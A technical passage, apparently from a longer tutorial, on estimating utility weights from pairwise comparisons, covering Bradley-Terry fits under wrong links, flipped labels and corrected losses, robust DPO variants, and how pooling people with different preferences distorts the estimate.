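g(θ) = σ(−yθ·x)·y·x.

This gradient is the signed feature difference from the previous section multiplied by a weight. The weight is the probability under θ of the outcome that did not happen, so surprising answers get more weight than expected ones. At θ = 0 the weight is 1/2 for every comparison, so the first step of gradient ascent from zero is the step size times half the unweighted average of y·x.

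This gradient equals the estimating function (w − σ(θ·x))·x from the first section, where w is 1 if the first option won and 0 otherwise. Its mean over pairs and the judge's noise is

E[g(θ)] = E[(σ(θ*·x) − σ(θ·x))·x].

At θ = θ* the bracket is zero for every x, so the expected gradient is zero whatever the distribution of x. Statisticians call this the score identity, because the score is their term for the gradient of the log-likelihood. It holds for any correct link F, where the gradient is y·F′(θ·x)/F(yθ·x)·x. At θ = θ*, with t = θ*·x, a win contributes F′(t)/F(t) with probability F(t) and a loss contributes −F′(t)/F(−t) with probability F(−t), so the two cancel in expectation.

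Away from θ*, let k(x) be the slope of the straight line that joins the points of the logistic curve at θ·x and θ*·x. The difference in the bracket is then k(x) times (θ* − θ)·x, and

E[g(θ)] = M·(θ* − θ), where M = E[k(x)·x·xᵀ].

The matrix M is positive semidefinite, because vᵀMv = E[k(x)(v·x)²] is never negative. So the average gradient never points away from θ*, but it is usually not proportional to the error θ* − θ. The shopper from the previous section has weights of 2 on quality and −1 on price, and the correlation between quality and price is 0.8. The first step from zero goes in the direction (1.2, 0.6) and makes the price weight positive. Later steps, which the plain average lacks, reverse this because M multiplies an error that shrinks to zero, and the fit ends at (2, −1).

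### When the solution is unique

The second derivative of the expected log-likelihood is −E[σ(θ·x)(1 − σ(θ·x))·x·xᵀ]. Kubkowski and Mielniczuk (2016), in *Active sets of predictors for misspecified logistic regression*, show that this matrix is negative definite whenever E[x·xᵀ] is positive definite. The log-likelihood then has a single peak. E[x·xᵀ] is positive definite when its smallest eigenvalue is above zero, which is equivalent to the feature differences spanning the space. If that eigenvalue is positive but small, the pairs barely test some combination of features.

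A finite data set needs one more condition. If some weight vector predicts every recorded answer correctly, then doubling it raises the likelihood, and doubling it again raises it further, so there is no finite maximum. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, avoid this by searching only among weight vectors of length at most B. They also assume that no option's feature vector is longer than L. Let Σ be the average of x·xᵀ over the n comparisons, d the number of features and α an allowed probability of failure. If Σ is invertible, their Lemma 3.1 says that with probability at least 1 − α

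√((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ*)) ≤ C·√((d + log(1/α))/(γ²n)),

where C is a constant and γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)).

The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in the utility gaps of the pairs the judge compared. To bound the error in the weights themselves, Ge and colleagues divide by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. A fit can therefore predict gaps well on pairs like those in the data and still badly misestimate the weight on a combination of features that hardly varied.

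The number γ is the slope of the logistic curve at a gap of LB. But two feature vectors of length L can differ by 2L, so the largest possible gap is 2LB. A later theorem in the same paper, on rankings split into pairs, uses the slope at 2LB, which is also the safe choice for Lemma 3.1. The slope falls from 0.105 at a gap of 2 to 0.0066 at a gap of 5, so the bound requires about 250 times as many comparisons at the larger gap. This is pessimistic because the variance of the estimate in large samples depends on the average slope in the data, and even if every gap were as large as 5, the number of comparisons would rise only about 16-fold.

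Ge and colleagues extend the bound to other links F, on the condition that F′(z)² − F″(z)F(z) stays above some positive number for all z. For the logistic link this expression equals σ³(1 − σ), which approaches zero as the gap grows in either direction. The condition as stated therefore excludes the logistic link, which it was meant to generalise, but it holds on any bounded range. In their setting features lie between 0 and 1 and the weights sum to 1, so no gap exceeds 1.

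A good estimate of θ* in this sense does not guarantee a good choice of option. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which picking the one with the highest estimated utility loses at least 0.1 in expected utility, no matter how many comparisons are collected. Options that rarely appear in the data have the least reliable estimates, and picking the highest estimate favours those whose utility is overestimated. They fix this by ranking each option by the lowest utility consistent with the error bound, and the loss then shrinks like 1/√n.

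Zhu and colleagues also study the case where judges rank K answers and the analyst splits each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, as OpenAI did for its InstructGPT language model. Under the standard ranking model, each pair taken alone follows Bradley-Terry, so the score of every pair still averages to zero at θ*, even though pairs from the same ranking are dependent. The fit to the split pairs converges to θ*, but it has a larger variance in large samples than a fit to the full rankings. Strictly, both estimators are only consistent, although Zhu and colleagues call them unbiased.

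### A wrong temperature

Suppose the judge's answers follow σ(θ*·x/τ) and the analyst fits σ(θ·x), as Zhu and colleagues do when they set the temperature to 1. The fitted model is still correct, because the weights θ*/τ reproduce every win probability. By the score identity, the fit converges to these weights whatever the distribution of x. For a judge with θ* = (4, 1) and a temperature of 2, it converges to (2, 0.5). The fitted weights have the right direction and correctly predict the win probabilities for further answers by the same judge. Their scale matters only if someone weighs the fitted utility against a quantity with its own units, such as a cost. If the temperature varies between judges, no single rescaling fits them all, and the analyst is pooling people with different utilities.

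### A wrong link shape

If the judge's true link is q, which is not logistic at any temperature, and the analyst still fits σ, then in general no θ reproduces all the win probabilities. The fit converges to θ_fit, the weights that minimize the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the true win probabilities and the predicted ones.

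Assuming that y depends on x only through the gap θ*·x and independent noise, Li and Duan proved that the compromise keeps the right direction under three conditions.

1. The fit minimises a loss that is convex in the predicted gap b·x (plus an intercept, if there is one).
2. The expected loss has a proper minimiser.
3. The feature differences are random draws from a distribution in which E[b·x | θ*·x] is a linear function of θ*·x, for every vector b.

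Any fit of this type is then consistent for θ* up to a multiplicative constant, whether its link is right or wrong. The proof uses only Jensen's inequality. For any candidate b, we hold the true gap t = θ*·x and the outcome y fixed and average the loss over what remains random in x. Because the loss is convex, this average is at least the loss at the average prediction. By the third condition, the average prediction is κt for some number κ, which is what the candidate κθ* would predict. So b does no better than κθ*, and the best candidate is a multiple of θ*.

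The logistic loss is convex, so it meets the first condition. A noiseless judge violates the second, because longer weight vectors along θ* always fit better. The third is the linear-conditional-mean condition under which least squares works. With a wrong link, the logistic fit therefore relies on the same assumption about the features as least squares. Its one advantage is that it doesn't need this assumption when the link is correct.

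Li and Duan also show that if x has an elliptical distribution, the usual significance tests of scale-free hypotheses, such as whether a weight is zero, remain valid with the wrong link after one rescaling of the test statistic.

The constant follows from the previous section's use of Stein's lemma. Setting the average score to zero gives E[q(θ*·x)·x] = E[σ(θ_fit·x)·x]. For Gaussian x the left-hand side is E[q′(θ*·x)]·Sθ* and the right-hand side is E[σ′(θ_fit·x)]·Sθ_fit. So θ_fit = ηθ*, where the constant η solves

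η = E[q′(θ*·x)]/E[σ′(ηθ*·x)].

It is positive for every increasing link. Kubkowski and Mielniczuk solved the equation numerically for independent standard normal features and several true links. Cauchy noise has much heavier tails than logistic noise, so a judge with a Cauchy link still makes mistakes at large gaps.

| True link | Length of θ* 0.2 | Length of θ* 0.86 | Length of θ* 1.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
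| Normal | 1.60 | 1.68 | 1.75 |
| Cauchy, scale 1 | 1.25 | 1.05 | 0.87 |
| Cauchy, scale 2 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

For short weight vectors, the constant is close to the ratio of the two links' slopes at zero, which is 1.596 for the normal link. As the vectors get longer, the constant rises for the normal link and falls for the Cauchy link. No single factor therefore converts logistic weights into normal ones exactly, although the error is modest over this range.

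### A link error that turns the answer by 90 degrees

Without the third condition, the direction can be arbitrarily wrong. In an example by Kubkowski and Mielniczuk, adapted here to comparisons, the judge cares only about the first feature, so θ* = (1, 0). The feature differences are ±(1, 1) and ±(7, 5). The judge's link is logistic for gaps up to 1, and for a larger gap t it equals the logistic function at 2t/3 + 1/3. This link is continuous, increasing and symmetric, so it is an admissible comparison link.

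The judge then answers the first pair as if its gap were 1 and the second as if its gap were 5. A logistic fit can match both exactly by solving

b₁ + b₂ = 1 and 7b₁ + 5b₂ = 5,

and the solution is (0, 1). The fit attributes the judge's whole preference to the feature that the judge ignores. At a gap of 7, a logistic judge would choose the weaker option about once in 1,100 comparisons and this one does so about once in 150. A discrepancy of less than 0.6 percentage points in one win probability has turned the estimate by a right angle.

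The example does not depend on discrete features, since small Gaussian clouds around the same points give nearly the same fit. Kubkowski and Mielniczuk prove, for a broad class of non-logistic links, that some distribution of features makes the fit select only irrelevant features. Their theorem does not establish how common such distributions are in practice.

Even when the fit is badly rotated, the fitted win probability minus one half and the true utility gap have a positive average product over the pairs in the data. This follows from taking the inner product of the zero-score equation with θ*. In the example, the fit gives the right winner for both training pairs. The guarantee does not extend to new pairs. For a feature difference of (1, −1), the true gap is 1 and the fitted gap is −1.

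### Flipped answers

Random label flips are the most studied kind of link error. Suppose each answer flips with probability ε < 1/2, through a misclick or a lapse of attention. This multiplies the mean outcome for every pair by 1 − 2ε, so the average of y·x shrinks by the same factor and keeps its direction. Detecting that average takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, which is 2.8 times at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%.

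A logistic fit is less lucky. The link it faces is now

q(t) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(t),

which levels off at ε and 1 − ε instead of 0 and 1. Bradley-Terry mistakes concentrate in close contests, while flips strike lopsided ones just as often, and no change of temperature can imitate that. Take the example from the first section, in which half of the comparisons have x = (1, 0), half have x = (0, 1) and θ* = (4, 1). With 10% flips, the first option wins 88.6% of the first kind of comparison instead of 98.2%, and the logistic fit converges to (2.05, 0.78). The ratio of the weights falls from 4 to 2.6. A flip rate of only 1% already lowers it to about 3.6.

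### The corrected loss

If ε is known, one can undo the damage on average. The aim is a loss ℓ̃ whose expected value over the flips equals the original loss ℓ on the unflipped answer. Since there are two possible answers, this gives two equations:

(1 − ε)·ℓ̃(y) + ε·ℓ̃(−y) = ℓ(y), for y = +1 and y = −1.

Solving them gives

ℓ̃(y) = ((1 − ε)·ℓ(y) − ε·ℓ(−y))/(1 − 2ε).

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues introduced this kind of unbiased estimate for any loss in binary classification in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, and allowed the two labels to flip at different rates. With comparisons, the rates differ if an inattentive judge tends to click the left-hand option.

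For the logistic loss the correction simplifies, because ℓ(−y) − ℓ(y) = yθ·x. Substituting this gives

ℓ̃(y) = ℓ(y) − (ε/(1 − 2ε))·yθ·x.

The corrected loss is the ordinary loss minus a linear term, so it is still convex. Its uphill gradient is the ordinary gradient plus ε/(1 − 2ε) times y·x, the signed feature difference averaged in the previous section. This constant term favours the recorded winner and compensates for wins lost to flips.

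*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) applies the correction to language models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on comparisons without first fitting a separate utility function. It uses the logistic loss and computes the gap between two answers from how much more likely each is under the trained model than under a fixed reference model. For policies that are log-linear in d parameters, and given good coverage of the features, the paper proves that the loss in utility relative to the best policy is of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε). Noise again multiplies the amount of data needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)².

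An analyst who knows ε can also fit the link q directly by maximum likelihood. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) reaches a similar method by reweighting the recorded answers. If the first option would win with probability p without flips and is recorded as winning with probability q, the paper's optimal ratio of the weights on recorded wins and recorded losses is p(1 − q)/((1 − p)q). Weights of p/q on wins and (1 − p)/(1 − q) on losses have this ratio and restore the balance of wins and losses that would occur without flips. Since p is unknown, the paper estimates it from the current model's utility gap. With these weights and a correct flip rate, the reweighted logistic gradient equals the likelihood gradient for the link q, up to a constant factor. Under this approach, no single answer has an extreme effect on the gradient,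 but the loss is not convex, so the search can end at the wrong point.

### A wrong flip rate

Let the true rate be ε and the assumed rate ε̂. The corrected loss then aims at a win probability of

1/2 + r·(σ(θ*·x) − 1/2), with r = (1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2ε̂).

If ε̂ is too low, r is below 1 and the fit behaves as though some flips remained. If ε̂ is too high, r is above 1, and for lopsided pairs the target exceeds 1. No finite gap produces a probability above 1, so the fit can keep lowering the loss by widening those gaps without limit. The table shows the result for θ* = (4, 1) and a true flip rate of 10%.

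| Assumed rate | First weight | Second weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.05 | 0.78 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 2.56 | 0.87 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 11% | 5.17 | 1.03 | 5.0 |
| 20% | no finite value | 1.44 | – |

Overestimating ε by one percentage point raises the first weight by almost 30%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5% to 20% as the range that covers most real annotation noise. In the table, rates in this range lead to anything from clear under-correction to an infinite weight, so ε should be estimated rather than set to a typical value from the literature. The best evidence comes from pairs so lopsided that no attentive judge would get them wrong, because the share of wrong answers on those pairs equals ε.

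Chance has a similar effect in small samples, even with the right ε. Suppose a judge compares the same pair ten times, with a utility gap of 1 and 10% flips. The ordinary estimate is infinite only if the first option wins all ten comparisons, which happens about 2% of the time. The corrected estimate is infinite if it wins nine or more, which happens about 13% of the time, because the flips cap the win probability at 90%.

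Recent experiments on language models also show that one global correction only partly offsets the effect of flipped labels. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in a data set about safe answers and tested the trained models on clean data. Models trained with the corrected loss or with an alternative called conservative DPO declined more slowly than those trained with plain DPO, but still got noticeably worse at the higher flip rates. Conservative DPO adds the loss on the reversed answer with weight ε, whereas the corrected loss subtracts it. Adding it keeps every gap finite but shrinks the gaps a second time instead of restoring them. The paper's own method, which limits updates that conflict with the model's current preferences, did best at every flip rate.

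Other methods judge each answer separately, since an answer against the better option is more likely to be a flip when the utility gap is large. With 10% flips, Bayes' rule implies that about 86% of such answers are flips at a gap of 4, but only 23% at a gap of 1, where the rest are honest mistakes. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the trained model's own gap to treat each pair as clean, flipped or tied. Across 57 combinations of data set, model and benchmark, its models won an average of 60.5% of comparisons against plain DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

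In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) keep full weight on comparisons consistent with the model and reduce it only on those that contradict the model. They prove that, in a linear model, this recovers the direction of θ* even when a fixed fraction of the answers is flipped, provided that the starting fit points in the correct direction. This condition matters because discounting contradictions can also reinforce the model's errors. Discounting them also removes honest mistakes, which carry the information about magnitude, so the guarantee covers only the direction.

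In simulations, the method had a lower average error than plain DPO, corrections based on a noise rate, and other recent robust methods. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped, the method's win rate didn't fall as flips increased, and it beat plain DPO trained on clean labels. It may have beaten DPO on clean labels because the original labels contain errors of their own, or because the weighting helps for reasons unrelated to flips. Undoing the artificial flips cannot explain the advantage, since the clean data had none.

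### Fitting the link together with the weights

The flipped link q is still an increasing function of the utility gap, so a method that works for any increasing link would handle flips at a constant rate without knowing that rate. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) develops three such methods for training language models. All three rely on the answers depending on a pair only through one number, its utility gap, which is θ·x for a linear utility.

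For each weight vector θ it tries, the first method sorts the comparisons by predicted gap, fits the increasing step function that best matches the recorded wins, and scores θ by the resulting likelihood. It then looks for the θ with the highest score. The step function is fast to compute, but the search is difficult because small changes in θ reorder the comparisons and make the score change abruptly.

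The second replaces the step function with a smooth curve. For each comparison, it estimates the win probability from the results of other comparisons with similar predicted gaps, and uses this estimate as the link. Errors in the curve have only a second-order effect on the final answer, so a moderately accurate curve is good enough. But the curve need not be increasing, so if all the weights change sign, its mirror image fits just as well. Determining the sign requires a separate check of whether predicted gaps correlate with recorded wins.

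The third method does not estimate a link. It takes one comparison that the first option won and one that it lost, and checks whether the predicted gap is larger in the one it won. This uses the sizes of the gaps, whereas maximum score, the classical estimator from the first section, uses only their signs. For training, Kallus replaces the yes-or-no comparison of gaps with the loss log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ + sⱼ))), where sᵢ and sⱼ are the predicted gaps in favour of the recorded winners of the two comparisons.

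With an unknown link, the utility is still identified up to scale, not just up to an increasing distortion, because gaps add up. The gap between a and c is the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c. If an increasing distortion m turns one set of valid gaps into another, then m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v), and an increasing function with this property is a straight line through the origin. The argument requires triples of options whose gaps fill a continuous range. The three-question example in the first section contained a single triple, and it left a wedge of possible directions.

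Kallus's target is the policy with the highest average utility within a fixed limit on departure from the reference model. This limit determines the scale, so utility needs to be known only up to scale. The main assumptions are that the class of models contains this best policy, that the data cover the answers the reference model would give, and that the noise for a pair depends only on its utility gap. Under these assumptions, the first method converges to the right policy, but its rate is not known. For simple model classes, the error of the other two shrinks roughly like √(log n/n), almost as fast as with a known link. For one richer class, the rates are about n^(−1/4) for the smooth curve and n^(−1/12) for the ranking method, so halving the error takes about 16 times as much data for the smooth curve and 4,096 times as much for the ranking method. These guarantees assume exact optimisation,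 and the ranking guarantee applies to the yes-or-no criterion, not the loss that replaces it in training.

Kallus's experiments hold the utility fixed and vary the link, which mixes two logistic curves shifted by s in opposite directions. At s = 0 the link is an ordinary logistic curve. At s = 1.5 the judge chooses almost at random when the utility gap is small, but picks the better option 56% of the time at a gap of 1 and 94% of the time at a gap of 2. In 1,000 runs with 1,000 simulated comparisons each, all methods did well at s = 0. As s grew, DPO got worse, and so did the ranking method, because its training loss is logistic. The step-function method was weaker at s = 0 but barely declined, and the smooth-curve method did best throughout.

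The second experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts. A reward model scored the answers, and simulated judges chose between them using the same family of links. DPO again performed worse as the link moved away from logistic, while the new methods were less affected. This time the ranking method was the most stable, and the other two were noisy. Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively because there were only four repetitions. No person made any of the choices, so the experiments show that a sufficiently wrong link harms DPO, but not how wrong the logistic link is for real judges. The new methods also cannot help when the flip rate or the noise differs between pairs with the same gap, because then no single link exists.

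### Answers without noise

For a judge who never errs, the link is a step from 0 to 1 at a gap of zero. Kallus's rates exclude this link because they require a positive slope, and the logistic fit has no finite solution for it. Ge and colleagues show in Theorem 8 that for some distributions of pairs, no method can recover the weights from noiseless answers, however many there are.

The proof uses the dominated pairs from the first section, where one option is better on every feature, and weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. One judge puts all the weight on the first feature, and another puts all of it on the second. Their weight vectors are √2 apart, but they give identical answers to every question. Any estimate must be at least √2/2 away from one of the vectors, which is a squared error of at least 1/2. Since an algorithm gets the same data from both judges, its squared error for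 one of them is at least 1/2 at least half the time.

The impossibility theorem is stated for every error level and failure probability below 1, but its proof only rules out a squared error below 1/2 at a failure probability below 1/2. With two features, a guess of equal weights never has a squared error above 1/2, so reaching an error level of 0.6 requires no data. The proof also covers only particular distributions of pairs. If the feature differences point in all directions, more noiseless answers narrow down the direction of θ* further.

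Bradley-Terry noise makes the same dominated pairs informative, as the first section showed, and they would still be informative if the noise had an unknown increasing link. For example, if the better option wins more often at a feature difference of (2, 1) than at (1, 2), the first weight must be larger than the second.

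## Comparisons pooled from people with different utilities

The analysis so far has assumed that a single weight vector underlies all the answers. Data sets for training language models usually contain a few answers from each of many people, who want different things. With a single judge, a wrong link function can distort the estimate, but pooling answers from different people distorts the estimate even when each person follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

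Suppose that one third of a population prefers option A to option B by 5 units of utility, and two thirds prefer B to A by 2. Everyone answers through the logistic link at temperature 1. The average utility gap is (5 − 2 − 2)/3 = 0.33 in favour of A. The share of comparisons that A wins is

(1/3)·σ(5) + (2/3)·σ(−2) = 0.331 + 0.079 = 0.41.

A single judge with a utility gap of 0.33 in favor of A would pick A 58% of the time. Only 41% of the pooled answers pick A, so a logistic fit to them puts B ahead by 0.36. With more answers, the fit converges to this wrong value.

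If the link were linear, the average win probability would equal the link applied to the average gap, but the link flattens at large gaps. A gap of 2 gives a win probability of 0.88, and a gap of 5 raises it only to 0.99, so the stronger preferences of A's supporters add little to A's share of wins. More noise makes the link closer to linear over the relevant range of gaps. Above a temperature of about 2.5, A wins more than half of the comparisons, and at a temperature of 10 it wins 50.8%.

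The pooled win rate can also disagree with a majority vote. If 60% of people prefer A by 0.5 and 40% prefer B by 3, A wins only 39% of comparisons. A preference's weight is roughly proportional to its size when the preference is weak, but levels off at about one vote when it is strong.

### Choosing a target

If θᵢ denotes person i's weights and θ̄ their average over the population, then the population-average utility of an option a is θ̄·φ(a). In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) aim to estimate this average, and justify the choice with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi proved that social utility must be the sum of individual utilities, up to a choice of scale and zero point, if individuals and society both choose consistently under uncertainty, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual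 is.

The theorem does not put different people's utilities in a common unit. Comparisons determine only the ratio of a person's weights to that person's temperature, so setting every temperature to 1 measures each person's utility in units of their own noise. Suppose that A's supporters in the example actually prefer A by only 2, but answer with less noise, at a temperature of 0.4. They would choose A just as often, but the average gap would now favour B by 0.67.

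This is one reason to prefer the majority's choice (B in the example), which depends only on the option each person prefers. But a majority can then impose a large loss on others for a small gain of its own.

Other targets lie between these two. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim et al., 2026) aims for a policy that reflects groups in proportion to their size, and lets the user trade this off against choosing the option that beats every other in pairwise comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) minimises the largest of the groups' losses, each measured relative to that group's own best policy. In the example, this means choosing A with probability 5/7, which gives each group an expected loss of 1.43.

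### How pooling reweights people

For Gaussian feature differences, Stein's lemma shows exactly how the logistic fit combines people. Aouad and colleagues prove that the fit is proportional to

E[w(θᵢ)·θᵢ], where w(θ) = E[σ′(θ·x)].

The outer average is over people and the inner one is over pairs, assuming that the pairs people see don't depend on their preferences. A person's weight w(θ) is half the scaling constant c for their signed feature differences, so it is smaller for people with strong preferences.

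For Gaussian x, the weight w(θ) falls only in proportion to 1/‖θ‖ as θ grows, so the length of w(θ)·θ rises towards a fixed ceiling. The fit therefore limits the influence of people with strong preferences but does not remove it. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the people who care most have no influence on the fit, because they wrongly take w(θ)·θ to go to zero. The table of norms in the section on signed feature differences shows the same ceiling for the normal link, where a person with weights ten times as long has about 1.4 times as much influence.

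This reweighting can rotate the estimate away from the average utility weights, even in a balanced population. In a counterexample by Aouad and colleagues, half of the people have utility weights (2, −1) and half have (0, 1), so the average is (1, 0). The features are independent standard normal variables. The logistic weights w are 0.141 for the first group and 0.207 for the second, so the fit points along (0.282, 0.065), which is 13 degrees from the average.

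The win rate depends on more than the average gap, so fitting a more flexible link would not help, and Kallus's methods for an unknown link do not apply. For example, the pairs x = (1, 0) and x = (1, 1) both have an average gap of 1, but the first option wins 69% of comparisons in one case and 73% in the other.

### What pooled answers cannot reveal

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves that, with one pairwise choice per person, no method can reliably find the option with the highest average utility. In the paper's construction, a small minority values one special option highly and the rest at zero. The majority gives the special option zero and every other option a small positive utility. The groups are sized so that every option beats every other exactly half the time. Because the answers are no different from coin tosses, any method can only guess which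 option is special.

The special option nevertheless has a higher average utility than the others, by a factor of

σ′(0)·B/(σ(B) − 1/2),

where B is the minority's utility gap in units of the noise. This is the ratio of the upper to the lower bound on the scaling constant for signed feature differences, and it approaches B/2 for large B. When there are many options, a guess almost always misses the special one and loses nearly this whole factor.

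Methods differ in how close they come to this limit. If both options in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda score, the share of comparisons each one wins. An option's rank then depends on its opponents. Gölz and colleagues show that picking the top-ranked option can lose a factor of about B when B is large, twice the unavoidable loss. A rule called maximal lotteries matches the limit. It selects a random mixture of options that on average wins at least half its comparisons against any other mixture. But in the example with options A and B, it also chooses option B, which has the higher win rate.

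Pooled answers also do not show how much people disagree. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that even infinitely many pooled answers cannot, in general, determine the variance of utility gaps across people. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) notes that an even split may come from people with lasting opposite preferences or from people with no clear preference who had to choose an answer.

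Comparisons between nearly identical options are an exception, because every smooth link is almost straight around a gap of zero. For small x, the pooled win rate is approximately

1/2 + σ′(0)·θ̄·x,

whatever the distribution of weights, provided that it has a finite mean. If features can vary continuously around zero and the link is known, the average weights are therefore identifiable, including their length. This does not contradict the result of Gölz and colleagues, because their options are separate items with nothing in between.

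However, near-ties take many comparisons to resolve. Suppose that A and B can be blended and that utility changes in proportion to the mixture. People compare B with a blend that is 1% A. The blend's utility minus B's is 0.05 for one third of them and −0.02 for the rest, and the blend wins 50.08% of comparisons. This favours moving towards A, as the average utility does, but it takes about 360,000 comparisons to reduce the standard error to the size of the excess over one half.

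### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a method that uses ordinary pairs and changes only the loss. Cross-entropy, the logistic loss used so far, penalises a fit for getting the size of a win probability wrong. The sign estimator instead looks for the unit-length θ that maximises the average of

y·sign(θ·x),

which means predicting as many recorded winners as possible. This is the maximum score criterion from the first section, applied to a population instead of one judge.

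It recovers the direction of θ̄ if the population is symmetric, meaning that θᵢ − θ̄ has the same distribution as its negative. A Gaussian distribution of weights, the standard choice in economics, satisfies this condition. The proof has three steps.

1. Fix a pair with average gap t and let e be a random person's deviation from it. The pooled win rate E[σ(t + e)] increases with t, and symmetry makes it 1/2 at t = 0. The option with the higher average utility therefore wins more than half the time.
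2. With unlimited data, the best prediction for each pair is its more frequent winner. The average weights θ̄ make this prediction everywhere, and any θ that predicts otherwise on a noticeable share of pairs scores lower.
3. If the feature differences have positive density around the origin, any two directions disagree on a noticeable share of pairs, so only the direction of θ̄ achieves the best score.

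In the counterexample above, the first option wins more than half the time exactly when its first feature is larger. The sign estimator therefore recovers (1, 0), although the logistic fit does not.

Aouad and colleagues also state a version for utilities that need not be linear, but its symmetry assumption is too weak. It assumes that each option's utility is distributed symmetrically around its average, whereas the proof needs the difference between two options' utilities to be symmetric. For example, three equally common types of people could have utilities that deviate from the average by 1, 0 and −1 for the first option and by 0, −1 and 1 for the second. Each option's deviations are symmetric, but their differences are 1, 1 and −2. If the first option's average utility is 0.1 lower than the second's, it still wins 51% of comparisons. The linear version avoids this problem because it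 assumes that the whole weight vector is distributed symmetrically.

The example with one third and two thirds also violates symmetry. The deviations from the average gap are +4.67 for one third of the people and −2.33 for the others, and no group has a deviation of −4.67. The sign estimator chooses B, as the logistic fit does. In a symmetric population, the average gap equals the median gap, so the average and the majority never disagree about a pair. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover populations where they disagree, and that disagreement is what makes the choice of target difficult.

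For finite samples, the proof bounds the angle between the estimate and θ̄ by a term of order (d/n)^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and n the number of answers. The bound requires bounded features and a minimum share of people whose weights are close to the average in any given direction. Earlier methods for estimating whole distributions of weights have rates like n^(−1/d), which are too slow to be useful when d is large. The exponent of the new bound does not depend on d, but its constant can be very large because it grows as pairs with nearly identical features become rarer.

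Finding the best θ exactly is computationally hard, so Aouad and colleagues replace sign(t) by the smooth curve 2σ(λt) − 1 and raise λ from 1 to 15 during training. The uphill gradient for one comparison is

2λ·σ′(λθ·x)·y·x.

This gradient gives the most weight to comparisons where the fitted probability is near one half and almost none to those where it is near zero or one, whichever option won. The logistic gradient instead gives the most weight to answers that were unlikely under the fitted model. The objective is also no longer convex, so the result can depend on the starting point.

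### Tests on simulated people

To measure the error, Aouad and colleagues needed a population whose average utility they knew. They took 200 "digital twins", profiles based on real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. They gave each profile to GPT-4o-mini, a language model, and recorded the model's probability of choosing each answer in 43,834 pairs from an Anthropic data set. They then fitted a vector of weights on 2,880 features to each profile's probabilities and treated the 200 vectors as the true population. They drew profiles at random, simulated their choices and gave the pooled choices to both estimators.

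With 200,000 answers, the sign estimator cut the angle between the estimate and the true average utility by nearly 35%. The table also includes a test with 12 times the original variance between personas. Disagreement is the share of pairs for which the estimate and the true average utility rank the two answers differently.

| Variance between personas | Angle, logistic | Angle, sign | Disagreement, logistic | Disagreement, sign |
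|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 12 times the original | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

An angle of 41.6° is still large. If feature differences pointed equally often in every direction, this angle would produce disagreement on 23% of pairs. The observed disagreement is 8%, which suggests that much of the angular error lies in directions in which the answers hardly differ.

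The personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the result is some evidence that the method tolerates violations. But the original population was fairly homogeneous: the choice probabilities of two random personas differed by only 10 percentage points on average. Raising the variance stretched everyone's deviations by the same factor, so it did not create a small minority with intense preferences. All personas also had the same link and temperature, so the problem of common units could not arise. Language models can predict about 88% of the twins' held-out survey answers, but this does not show that they judge chatbot answers as the same people would.

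The ICML 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback, where the method again predicted preferences more accurately than the standard one. These data contain choices but not utilities, so they can't show whether the method's estimate is closer than the standard one's to the population's average utility.

### Asking people for more

Other methods make weaker assumptions about the population but need more from each person. The table compares the requirements for linear utilities.

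| Data from each person | Main assumptions | What the data identify |
|---|---|---|
| One pairwise choice | Symmetric population | Direction of the average weights |
| One choice between near-ties | Known link slope at zero | Average weights |
| One choice among three options | Logistic noise, varied features | Distribution of weights |
| Many varied pairwise choices | Logistic link | That person's weights |

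Chidambaram and colleagues show why one pairwise choice per person cannot identify the distribution of weights. If half of the population has weights θ and half has −θ, every comparison splits evenly, whatever θ is. The average weight is always zero, so the example does not rule out estimating the average.

Choices among three options can distinguish these populations. Suppose the options have values −1, 0 and 1 on a single feature. If everyone has weight zero, each option gets a third of the choices. If half of the people have weight 2 and half have weight −2, every pair is still evenly split, but only 12% choose the middle option from all three. The logistic curve has a slope but no curvature where the utility gap is zero, so comparisons between nearly tied options can be used to estimate the average weights but not their spread. The choice probabilities for three options do have curvature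 there, so they also carry information about the spread.

Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from an econometric theorem by Fox and colleagues. One choice among at least three options identifies the whole distribution of weights if the features vary over an open set around zero, people's weights are independent of the options they see, and the moments of the distribution do not grow too fast. An analyst who knew this distribution could compute the average, the majority's choice for any pair, or the loss to each group. But the theorem gives no rate for finite samples.

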